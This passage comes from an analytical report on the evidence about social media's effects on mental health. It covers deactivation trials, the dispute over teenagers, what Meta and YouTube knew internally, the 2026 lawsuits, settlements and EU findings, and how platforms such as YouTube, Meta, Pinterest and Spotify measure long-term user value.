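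Not every trial showed a benefit. In the Douyin experiment described earlier, people who gave up the app for four weeks reported worse mental health. In a meta-analysis reported by PsyPost, complete breaks from social media produced no significant change in positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction.

If the harm accumulates, people should benefit more the longer they stay away, but reviews disagree on whether they do. In the 2026 preprint, longer trials showed larger effects on depression. Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern. In the review PsyPost describes, the length of the break made no difference, but the breaks lasted only from a day to nearly a month, which limits what the review can show about effects that build up over years.

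### The argument about teenagers

Mental health among young Americans has worsened since smartphones and social media spread. Braghieri and colleagues cite survey data in which the number of 18- to 23-year-olds reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Haidt argues, most fully in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), that social media is a major cause, above all for girls. Haidt and Rausch write in *An Overview of Social Media Experiments on Anxiety, Depression, and Well-Being* (2024) that few scholars dispute the correlation between social media use and depression or anxiety, especially among girls and heavy users. Scholars disagree about whether one causes the other.

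The best-known sceptics are the psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed three surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain, and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. At that maximum, a teenager who used technology one standard deviation more than average would be expected to report wellbeing about 0.06 standard deviations lower. Haidt and his collaborators reply that this figure combines social media with television and games, and girls with boys, and that the link is considerably stronger for girls who use social media.

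Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024, argued that researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found no effects, small effects or mixed results. She also questioned the direction of causation, because teenagers who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or differently.

In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), Orben, Przybylski and colleagues analysed a British survey that follows the same households from year to year. Girls who used social media more than usual at ages 11 to 13 tended to be less satisfied with life a year later, as did boys at 14 and 15 and both sexes at 19. Orben and Przybylski are prominent sceptics of such harm, but these results are consistent with a delayed harm at particular ages. Lower satisfaction also predicted more social media use a year later, which is evidence that the relationship runs in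 both directions.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether social media depresses children, as Haidt's side argues and the sceptics doubt. Every study in Burnell and colleagues' review used college students or adults, with an average age of 23, and the 2020 deactivation study excluded people under 18. None of these studies could detect a harm specific to 12-year-olds, so the small effects on adults don't rule one out.

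Two calculations compare social media's effects with the decline in young people's mental health, and they are often read as estimates of how much of it social media caused. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, under assumptions they call relatively strong. Allcott and colleagues note that psychological distress among 18- to 24-year-olds worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, and that leaving Instagram improved mood in that age group by about 17% of that amount. They warn that this figure doesn't measure Instagram's share of the trend, because one person leaving for a few weeks is very different from a whole country adopting an app over 15 years.

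### Weeks, years and whole classrooms

A short experiment can miss a large harm that builds up and heals slowly. Suppose years of use had lowered a person's wellbeing by 0.5 SD, and half of that damage would heal after three years away. About 2% would heal during the five extra weeks away in the 2020 experiment, improving wellbeing by 0.011 SD. Even that experiment could not have detected an improvement that small, because the margin of error around its Facebook estimate was about ±0.03 SD. The 0.060 SD that people gained must have come from something that responds within weeks, such as fewer irritations or less time spent comparing themselves with others.

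Experiments on scattered individuals also miss the effects of a whole group using a platform. Suppose, with invented figures, that using an app lowers a student's wellbeing by 0.05 SD, and that living among classmates who use it lowers it by another 0.05, because parties and gossip have moved there. Being the only one absent lowers it by a further 0.02. A student whom researchers pay to leave gains 0.05 and loses 0.02, so the experiment shows a benefit of 0.03. If the whole class left, each student would gain 0.10. Facebook reached whole campuses at once, which is one reason to take the college study seriously despite its age. Comparing users with non-users in the same school can also understate the harm, because the non-users suffer some of it too.

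Correlations can also exaggerate the harm. Depression may make someone scroll more, and, as Braghieri and colleagues point out, the end of a relationship can leave a person both unhappier and with more free evenings. Following the same people over time removes stable differences between them, but it doesn't remove events like a break-up. Allcott and colleagues calculated what they would have concluded about their own participants without the experiment. Comparing heavy and light users, or tracking changes in the same user, gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. It would therefore be a mistake to correct a correlation by assuming that it is always too high.

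### How much of the harm comes from ranking?

The evidence that engagement ranking harms wellbeing is weaker than the evidence that the platforms do. Adults who left Facebook became slightly happier within weeks, but they gave up much more than a ranked feed and replaced most of their time on it with other ranked feeds. The college study found harm that grew over time, but the site had no feed. When researchers changed the ranking and kept people on the platform, they detected no effect on wellbeing.

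These null results rule out a large effect over a few weeks or months, but not a small one. If ranking were responsible for a third of the harm people escaped by leaving Facebook in 2020, its effect would be 0.02 SD. Gauthier and colleagues could measure political opinions only to within about 0.085 SD, and if their wellbeing measure was similarly precise, they would almost certainly have missed an effect that small. Stray and colleagues could detect a smaller change, 0.027 SD in polarization, but their algorithms adjusted the platforms' rankings rather than removing them. As with political opinions, any lasting damage from earlier use would have been present in both groups.

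Ranking could still harm people indirectly by keeping them on the app for longer. People did spend less time on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok when researchers removed the personalised ranking, but the evidence that time on the platform causes harm is weaker. If it did, heavy users should benefit most from leaving, and in the 2020 experiment they benefited no more than light users. In the 2026 preprint, heavier users did benefit more, but only on anxiety. For adults, the measured harm attributable to engagement ranking is therefore close to zero over a few months, and nobody has measured it over years. No experiment described here has measured it in young teenagers.

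## What did the platforms know, and how long did correction take?

Outside researchers have mostly found small effects on users over weeks and months. The platforms have far more data, and some of their staff studied the same questions without publishing the results. Outsiders know about this work mainly from leaked files, interviews with former staff and documents companies had to hand over in lawsuits. These records help establish how long a ranking choice stayed in place after someone inside the company noticed a problem with it.

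The second column of the table gives the earliest warning now public, so staff may have noticed something sooner.

| Change deployed | First internal sign of harm | Public disclosure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018: Facebook ranks its feed for "meaningful social interactions" | By 2019: staff connect the new weights with angrier and less accurate posts | September 2021: leaked documents | 2020 and 2021, in parts: lower weights for angry reactions and for some political and health posts |
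| 2012: YouTube ranks by watch time | By 2016: an engineer proposes that YouTube stop recommending videos that nearly break its rules | April 2019: press report on the rejected proposals | January 2019: YouTube begins to demote such videos |
| 2016: Instagram replaces its chronological feed with a ranked one | 2019 and 2020: surveys of teenagers, then a deactivation study | September 2021 for the surveys, November 2025 for the study | 2024: default restrictions for teenagers; 2026: time limits under a legal settlement |

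Each row contains two delays, one before the first warning and one after it. During the first, the company may have been unable to see the harm because its logs recorded only quick reactions. During the second, somebody had seen a problem, but the company was disputing the evidence or unwilling to pay for a fix. By the dates in the table, the second delay lasted about a year at Facebook, about three years at YouTube and at least four years at Instagram.

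### Facebook's points for comments

Facebook made the 2018 change, which favoured posts that started conversations, because its researchers had concluded that passive scrolling was bad for people and talking with friends was good for them. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, which began reporting on them in September 2021. According to the newspaper, the ranking formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. The formula treated comments as a sign of friendly conversation, but arguments also produce comments.

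Facebook staff found that reshared posts contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation and abuse. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had made their messages more negative because the new formula rewarded this. Staff proposed removing a bonus for posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing, and Facebook did so for political and health posts in 2020. According to an internal note on a meeting with Zuckerberg, he didn't want to extend the change if it would noticeably reduce the interactions that the formula was built to increase.

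The angry reaction at first counted as much as five likes. The Washington Post, which saw the same files, reported that Facebook cut its weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall. The experiment in which Guess and colleagues removed Facebook's ranked feed ran that autumn, so the formula it tested gave angry reactions no weight.

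Facebook replied that people will exploit any ranking formula and that it had staff working to catch such problems. Its staff saw the harm, and the company acted on part of it. It made the easiest corrections first and limited the one that threatened its main metric. The documents are good evidence that the formula changed what people saw and what politicians posted, but they don't measure how it affected users' beliefs.

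### YouTube's borderline videos

YouTube calls a video borderline if it comes close to breaking the rules but doesn't. In practice, the company has grouped these videos with harmful misinformation, such as false cures for serious illnesses. A platform can choose not to recommend a video but still let people find it by searching.

Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that YouTube staff had proposed this for years. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who left Google in 2016, said the company had turned down his version of the idea. YouTube was then pursuing a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

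YouTube announced in January 2019, before Bloomberg's report appeared, that it would recommend borderline videos less often, starting in the United States. It used ratings from human evaluators to train the system that identifies these videos. That December, it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube defined the category and measured the fall itself. Without knowing how much of this viewing there was before, outsiders can't tell how much exposure the change prevented.

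YouTube staff saw harm from its recommendations, but executives disputed that the system favoured extreme videos. Neal Mohan, then head of product, said in 2019 that such videos did not hold viewers better than other videos. If he was right, demoting them should have cost YouTube little advertising revenue, and its earlier demotion of tabloid-style videos had coincided with a small rise in watch time. Revenue is therefore unlikely to explain the whole delay. YouTube may also have been reluctant to judge lawful videos, which its removal rules had let it avoid doing. Researchers still haven't settled whether the recommendations changed what viewers believed.

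### What Meta's researchers saw on Instagram

The 2021 leak also included slides from 2019 and 2020 on teenagers who used Instagram. Among teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that press reports had made this sound like a finding about all girls. It also said that, on most of the problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped them than said it harmed them.

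Meta was right about what the percentage measured. The survey also relied on teenagers' own judgments of what had caused their feelings, and people can overestimate or underestimate a cause. The slides gave Meta good reason to run an experiment, and by 2020 it had tried one.

Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, according to Reuters' account of court filings by US school districts that were unsealed in November 2025. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta staff attributed the result partly to negative press coverage that participants had absorbed, although some of their colleagues believed the effect was real. Meta ended the study, and its spokesman said this was because the method was flawed.

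The objection about press coverage is partly valid, since it applies to any trial in which people know they have given up an app. But researchers usually respond to a flawed pilot by running a better one, and in the autumn of 2020 Meta did take part in a much larger, six-week deactivation experiment, which Allcott and colleagues published in 2025. Mercury therefore adds little to what is known about the size of the effect, and results from people who stopped using Facebook are weak evidence about teenagers on Instagram. But Mercury does show that by 2020 Meta had experimental evidence of harm and didn't publish it.

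The US states that sued Meta later relied heavily on the company's own research and messages, according to EPIC, a digital rights group. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied in court in August 2026 that he had hidden safety information from the public (The Pulse of NH, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case*, 2026).

### One verdict and many settlements

Thousands of people, school districts and local governments are suing social media companies in US courts. Judges and lawyers pick a few cases, called bellwethers, to try first so that both sides can see how juries respond.

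The first of these cases to reach a jury in Los Angeles involved a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed features including recommendations and autoplay for her depression, poor body image and suicidal thoughts. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that jurors also found that the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately. They awarded her $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%. On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies are appealing.

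No later bellwether case in that court has reached a verdict. Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., were due to go to trial against Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, in the autumn. Meta settled with both, and CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports that Snap settled on 2 November, during jury selection.

The states' case ended in a similar way. The federal trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August, and on 26 August Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory without admitting wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. Meta will pay about $11.7 billion over ten years, and up to $5 billion more if rival platforms sign comparable agreements. Figures in The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026)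 put the maximum at about $17.2 billion once other payments are included, such as $459 million for older privacy claims. Meta and many news reports round this up to $18 billion. Even the maximum would average less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue for each year of payments.

Florida and New Mexico stayed out of the settlement. New Mexico has since won the largest penalty of all, $25 billion in October, but WSVN's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* reports that it was for misleading statements about privacy on Facebook, so it falls outside this timeline. In a separate, more relevant New Mexico case, a jury ordered Meta in March to pay $375 million for breaking child-protection laws. In August a judge added $567 million and ordered changes to Meta's apps, having concluded that the company contributed to a youth mental health crisis. Meta is contesting both judgments.

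### What the August settlement changes

The settlement applies to users under 18. Its main terms on design fall into two groups.

| Term | How it applies |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, not counting messages and long videos | On by default; only a parent can lift it |
| Pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes | Mandatory |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m., apart from limited messaging and settings | On by default; a teenager needs a parent's approval to change it |
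| Hidden counts of likes | On by default |
| A feed that is not personalised | Optional for the teenager; a parent can require it |
| Autoplay switched off | Optional for the teenager; a parent can require it |

The details of the pauses come from the Alabama Attorney General's Office announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). An independent auditor will monitor compliance for ten years. If rival platforms accept equivalent terms, the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and the daily allowance will fall to one hour per app.

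Most of the compulsory terms reduce the time teenagers spend on the feed. The main term that affects ranking is optional, and none of the reported terms changes how the default feed scores posts. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, compares the time limit to allowing someone two hours of cigarettes a day in Boston 25 News' *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, and wants Meta to address what the recommender shows teenagers.

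The "Digital Addiction" experiment gives some reason to expect the limits to work better than the options, since firm limits cut adults' use but few participants had looked for such a tool beforehand. Teenagers may react differently, and those who reach the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. That is presumably why the states tied $5 billion to agreement by Instagram's rivals. TikTok agreed in September to time limits for teenagers in a separate settlement with Alabama.

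The settlement may be most useful to the research described in this report as a source of data. Its time limits would begin on a fixed date in nearly every state but not in Florida. Unless Meta introduces them nationwide, researchers could compare changes in teenagers' mental health in Florida with changes elsewhere. That comparison would be limited, though, because Florida is only one state and differs from the others in ways besides the settlement.

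### Why a verdict is not a measurement

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether two companies' negligence harmed one woman. An experiment estimates an app's average effect on users, so its result can differ from the jury's verdict without either being wrong.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an app lowers the wellbeing of 20 teenagers in every 1,000 by one standard deviation and raises that of another 100 by 0.2 standard deviations. The average effect is zero, but the 20 are badly hurt. Suppose another app lowers everybody's wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations. The total harm is larger, but no single teenager could prove it in court, because a change that small can't be separated from the effects of everything else that happened that year. Lawsuits can reveal concentrated harm that doesn't show up in an average, but they will usually miss harm that is spread thinly.

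The jury also couldn't observe K.G.M. growing up without the apps. FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the defence blamed her problems on abuse by her parents and questioned whether "social media addiction" is a valid scientific idea. The jurors were not unanimous. Lawyers also choose severe cases to bring, so plaintiffs are unlikely to resemble the average user.

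The dollar amounts are even weaker evidence about harm. Half of the $6 million was punitive, and one juror told reporters that the jury wanted the companies "to feel it", according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The August settlement reflects what Meta was willing to pay to avoid a trial. The states argued that penalties in that trial could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* (2026).

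Meta argues publicly that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app. That is a reasonable reading of the average effects, which are small and mixed, but a weaker answer to the claim that an app harmed a particular person, since a harm can have several causes. Google argues that YouTube is a streaming service, not social media. The label matters little to a claim about design, because YouTube also recommends videos and plays them automatically.

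Trials are better evidence of what companies knew because they bring out documents that would otherwise stay private. *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles jury saw a slide with the argument that winning teenagers meant bringing them in "as tweens". But using internal research against the company that did it gives other companies a reason to stop doing such research. The compulsory, published holdouts that Moehring and colleagues propose would weaken that incentive, because a company could no longer protect itself by not studying its product's effects.

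### The free-speech objection

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided this protection by suing over the platforms' design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations.

Mike Masnick, no admirer of Meta, argues in *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (Techdirt, 2026) that design and content can't be separated. He imagines an Instagram with the same features but only videos of paint drying. Nobody would be addicted to it, he argues, so the content must be responsible. He fears that if ranking and displaying posts count as product design, small forums and search engines will face the same lawsuits.

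The thought experiment shows that these features need appealing content to do harm, but they may still add to that harm. In the TikTok trial by Masciantonio and Gugushvili, turning off personalisation reduced problematic use even though the same app and its videos remained available. Design can therefore have an effect of its own, but this doesn't settle the legal question, because a recommender chooses which videos to show somebody, and that resembles what an editor does.

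Higher courts may decide the matter in the appeals from the March verdict. The August settlement leaves it open because settlements create no precedent. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers worry the states obtained concessions that a law or court could not constitutionally have imposed.

### The European Commission and the ranking signal

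European regulators have come closer to regulating the ranking itself. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission can therefore act against a platform for managing a risk badly, without proving that the platform made a particular person ill.

The European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026, which TikTok called "categorically false", and a similar one against Meta on 10 July. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) alleges that Meta disregarded available information about how long minors use its apps at night, and that users can easily dismiss its time-management tools. The Commission asks Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender less engagement-oriented.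 Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable. In September a Commission spokesperson said that the US settlement was not enough to close the case (Eunews, 2026).

On 6 November the Commission criticised TikTok's "For You" feed for showing more videos about sadness or body image to people who watch them, even after they tell the app they aren't interested. The Commission's suggested changes, listed in Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), include relying more on what users say they want, no longer using viewing time to choose videos, and testing the algorithm regularly. TikTok says the Commission has misrepresented how its platform works.

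These findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them or offer changes. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. *TikTok gefährdet mentale Gesundheit* (wallstreet-online) reports that the Commission has not fined TikTok since opening its first case under the law in February 2024.

Dropping viewing time would remove one quick signal, but likes, shares and rewatches arrive just as fast. Relying on users' stated preferences would bring recommendations closer to what users endorse, but it would not narrow the gap between when the system gets feedback and when harm appears. Regular testing could reveal delayed harm, but only if TikTok ran the tests for months and measured more than use of the app.

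## What do the platforms' long-term value metrics measure?

YouTube, Meta, Pinterest and Spotify have each described a metric meant to measure value that lasts longer than a click. Some record what users think of the service, while others record only whether users come back to it.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four uses of a metric. It can be the whole company's goal, a team's target over six to twelve months, the deciding figure in a one- or two-week test before a launch, or a term in the scoring formula. A platform can therefore truthfully call long-term value its goal while its formula still adds up predicted clicks and replies. The review grew out of a day-long workshop with 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, so some of its claims rest on experience that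 the companies haven't published.

Retention is the usual long-term goal, but engineers can't easily build it into the ranking formula, because the formula scores one post at a time and users decide whether to return after seeing hundreds. The workshop participants knew of no agreed way to find the weights that maximize retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and estimates from ordinary logs would mix the effect of the feed with differences between users. Platforms therefore look for something they can measure sooner.

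### Stars for videos

YouTube asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars. It counts their time on the video as "valued watch time" only if they rate it four or five. If three people each watch a 20-minute video and rate it five, three and two, YouTube records 60 minutes of watch time and 20 minutes of valued watch time.

Viewers don't rate most of the videos they watch. YouTube says its engineers trained a model on the ratings they collect so that it can predict the ratings other viewers would have given. They keep some real ratings out of the training data to check the predictions, but the company's account doesn't include the results.

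Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about individual items, and several platforms have built models to predict the answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Suppose half of all ratings are high and the model predicts a high rating half of the time. At that correlation, a video predicted to get a high rating would get one 60% of the time, and a video predicted to get a low rating would get a high one 40% of the time. Such predictions are useful across billions of recommendations, but they are a weak guide to how a user will rate any one video.

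Valued watch time should narrow the endorsement gap, because a viewer who sits through a video and feels cheated can give it two stars. It is less suited to measuring regret about a whole evening. Someone who watches six good videos between midnight and two in the morning may honestly give each of them four stars and still wish they had gone to bed. The rating also can't reflect a harm that the viewer hasn't noticed yet.

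Ratings also miss harm to third parties. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that the company had adopted a new internal metric before settling how to define it, and quoted the researcher Becca Lewis, who warned that extreme channels have devoted audiences. The five latest videos on one channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also use ratings as a protest, as when they mass-disliked YouTube's own review of 2018. YouTube accepts part of this criticism. It notes that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and for news and information it lets human evaluators' quality judgments override the satisfaction signals.

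By 2026 YouTube was describing its aim more broadly. Its help pages list "Maximize long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the algorithm's two goals. In an interview published on 1 September, Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said the aim was long-term user value, which he described as people returning and feeling that the platform had delivered. He said that no single metric indicates value well, and that a viewer may keep watching a video while waiting for a payoff that never comes. He added that the weight of each signal varies by person and device, and for the same person over time.

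PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the interview, points out that it contained no supporting data and that the interviewer also works for YouTube. Beaupré's description also combines whether viewers return with how they feel, and he didn't explain how the system treats viewers who keep returning and feel worse for it.

### Asking people whether they will be back

Meta's researchers have tried to find a survey question that predicts retention. In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested one that asks people how likely they are to return to the platform for similar posts. Users answered on a five-point scale immediately after a recommended video. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked separate groups of users two older questions, about whether the video was worth their time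 and how well it matched their interests.

They then built a model to predict whether each person would return the next day, which they defined as watching more than a minimal number of recommended videos. The model used four weeks of the person's activity, that day's activity, their reactions to the video and some background details. It was right 78% of the time without any survey answer and 83% of the time with the answer to the new question. The two older questions made no significant difference.

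The paper presents this as an advantage of the new question, which it is for predicting retention. But it also means that, once the model had data on a person's behaviour, adding their answers about whether a video had been worth their time improved its predictions of whether they would return by almost nothing. People's average answers to the two questions about the same kind of content had a correlation of 0.63, but the questions still measure different things, and the researchers favoured the one that tracks use.

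A second model predicted how each user would answer the question for each video. The ranking system raised a video's score if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76%, lowered it if the chance was below 38%, and otherwise left it alone. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large as the gain. Content reports fell by 1.4%, and use of the "not interested" button fell by 2.6%.

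The fall in complaints is some evidence that people liked the changed feed better, and a model that merely found more compulsive videos might not have reduced complaints. But Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day return and a two-week test can't establish value to users over a longer period.

### Pinterest's saves and sessions

On Pinterest, saving an image, called a Pin, is a more deliberate signal than most quick ones, because users save Pins to boards they can return to. Pinterest engineers Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) found in *Save, Revisit, Retain* that users tap on about 9% of saved Pins again within a week, mostly in the first three days. They trained the ranking model to predict whether a user would save a Pin and then revisit it, counting taps within the week and same-day glances as revisits. They gave this prediction 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save.

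The A/B test ran for two months in the spring of 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Revisits to saved Pins within a week rose by 1.18%, total time on Pinterest by 0.39% and active users by 0.1%.

The new term also changed what people saved. Saves rose most in topics that people often revisit, such as beauty and architecture, and did worst in topics such as finance and health. This is a side effect of the chosen proxy. Someone who saves a page about back pain, follows its advice and recovers has no reason to look at it again, so the system treats that page as less valuable than a picture of a kitchen the person keeps going back to.

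Pinterest extended the method to signals from the rest of the user's visit in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first looked for behaviour that precedes a lasting increase in use. Among people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, about 4% were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. A model using the earlier behaviour was only moderately good at distinguishing these people from the rest. Given one person from each group, it had a 65% to 70% chance of picking the one who became more active, compared with 50% for guessing.

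The most useful finding was that saving and exploring in depth were better signs that someone would become a regular user than looking briefly at many kinds of content. People who browsed briefly and widely had at first seemed more likely to become regular users, but the relationship reversed after the researchers accounted for how much content each person had seen. They therefore added terms to the ranking for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the visit, and for content outside a person's usual interests. They also added a penalty for Pins that people open and abandon almost at once.

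Part of the justification for these terms is that users return sooner after longer visits. The typical user came back about 2.2 hours sooner after visits of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. Wang and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and keen users would both stay longer and return sooner whatever the feed did. The justification also depends on longer visits being a good sign. Kleinberg and colleagues' two-self model gives reason to doubt this, because content that is hard to stop consuming lengthens visits too.

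### Forecasting a late outcome from early ones

Pinterest's engineers chose their proxies by checking what tends to precede later use. Economists have a more formal method for estimating a change's long-term effect before the late results arrive. It relies on surrogates, which are early outcomes that stand in for late ones. In medicine, a fall in cholesterol may stand in for the heart attacks that a drug prevents years later. The surrogate index, which Athey and colleagues proposed in 2016, combines several early outcomes into one forecast of the late outcome.

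The method uses two sets of data. In past records, analysts can see both the early outcomes and the late one, so they calculate the average late outcome for people with each pattern of early outcomes:

index(*s*) = average late outcome in past data among people with early outcomes *s*

In a new experiment, they have only the early outcomes. They give each participant the index value that matches, and compare the groups:

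estimated long-run effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

The estimate is right only if the treatment affects the late outcome entirely through the early outcomes in the index. The relationship between early and late outcomes must also be the same as in the past data.

Here is an invented case in which the main assumption fails. A platform wants to know how sending more notifications will affect use a year later. In its past data, users' active days in the twelfth month averaged 4 plus twice their active days in the first week.

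| | Usual notifications | More notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Days active in the first week | 4 | 4.5 |
| Days active in month twelve, as forecast | 12 | 13 |
| Days active in month twelve, in fact | 12 | 11.4 |

The index forecasts a gain of one day, but the true effect is a loss of 0.6 days. The extra notifications brought people back in the first week, but they also annoyed a fifth of the group into switching notifications off. Those people visited less for the rest of the year. First-week visits don't reflect this later drop, so testing the change on ten times as many people would make the forecast more precise but still wrong.

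The platform could fix the index by adding a second early outcome. Suppose past data show that people who switch notifications off are active on 8 fewer days in month twelve than others with the same first week. If a fifth of the treatment group has switched them off, the forecast falls by 1.6 days, from 13 to the correct figure of 11.4. But analysts can add only the early outcomes they thought to record, and they can't be sure they have found enough without waiting the year.

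The method works for any late outcome that appears in the past data. The published systems forecast use of the platform, but a platform that had asked the same users about their sleep every year could try to forecast sleep.

### Spotify's two-month target

To recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to, Spotify scores each show by multiplying the chance that the user will start it by the number of days, out of the next 60, on which the user would then listen to it. A celebrity interview show that 10% of people would try, and then listen to on an average of 4 days, would score 0.4. A history series that 6% would try, and then listen to on an average of 12 days, would rank higher with a score of 0.72, although a ranking based on clicks would put the interview show first.

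This score has a drawback for new shows, because nobody has yet had 60 days to listen to them. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that avoids the delay. It starts with the relationship between early and later listening on Spotify's older shows, then updates its estimate for a new show each day as listeners return or don't. Unlike a standard surrogate index, it doesn't assume that the early days contain all the relevant information, and it tracks the uncertainty that remains in its estimate. On past data, its forecasts were fairly accurate after ten days.

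The researchers also simulated a system that judged each show by whether listeners returned the day after discovering it. It did poorly throughout, and it kept making bad choices because more data couldn't correct a signal that favored the wrong shows. This shows that a return visit can be too early a signal, though it doesn't refute Meta's use of next-day return, since returning to a podcast differs from opening an app.

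Spotify ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group's recommender used the same score but learned only from listeners who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier. Each recommendation of a recently released show led to over 50% more days of listening in the following 60 days than in the comparison group. Across all podcasts in the part of the app tested, listening days per recommendation rose by 7%, but the number of new shows people tried fell slightly, so the system would have failed a test judged on that number.

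These figures count only listening that followed directly from a recommendation, so they don't show how much people listened in total or what they gave up to do it. Zhang and colleagues built on earlier work at Spotify whose main hypothesis was that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction by helping people form "item-level listening habits". The system therefore treats a habit as a form of satisfaction. That assumption is plausible for a weekly history podcast that somebody chose, but less so for a feed that picks the next video.

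### When a short test has the wrong sign

Spotify's loss of new discoveries and its gain in listening came from two different measurements. In other experiments, the same measurement changed direction over time.

Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer penalties for low-quality content. The most important penalties were for clickbait and pages made mainly to show adverts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everybody else. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month figure from leaked documents and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

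When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but had recovered by three months and ended up higher. Pinterest first penalized quickly abandoned Pins using a one-second cut-off for all users. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were becoming less active. The engineers lowered the cut-off for those users to half a second, and in a second, month-long test the trend was positive for both regular and less regular users.

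A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have led the companies to the wrong decision in the first two cases. Perhaps people enjoy clickbait for a while and then tire of a service that is full of it. If so, a platform that waits long enough can see in its own activity figures that it has been harming its product. Published cases can't show how often short tests mislead, though, because companies choose which experiments to describe, and results that change sign make better stories.

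Perhaps more often, the long-term effect has the same sign as the short-term effect but a different size. When Facebook tested a partly chronological feed before 2020, time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In a 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, time on the site was 20% lower on average over three months.

All of these results concern activity. They support using late activity rather than early activity as a guide, but people could be more active after two years and no better off.

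### A regretted habit also brings people back

People may return to a service because they value it, because they have formed a habit they dislike, or because their friends are there and no other service is a substitute. The log looks the same in each case. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, though it otherwise uses retention as its measure of success.

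Suppose a platform tests two feeds on 100 people each, with these invented results a month later.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| People still using the app | 60 | 66 |
| Of those, glad they do | 54 | 40 |
| Of those, wish they used it less | 6 | 26 |

A team judged on retention would launch feed B because more users came back to it, even though it turned many satisfied users into reluctant ones.

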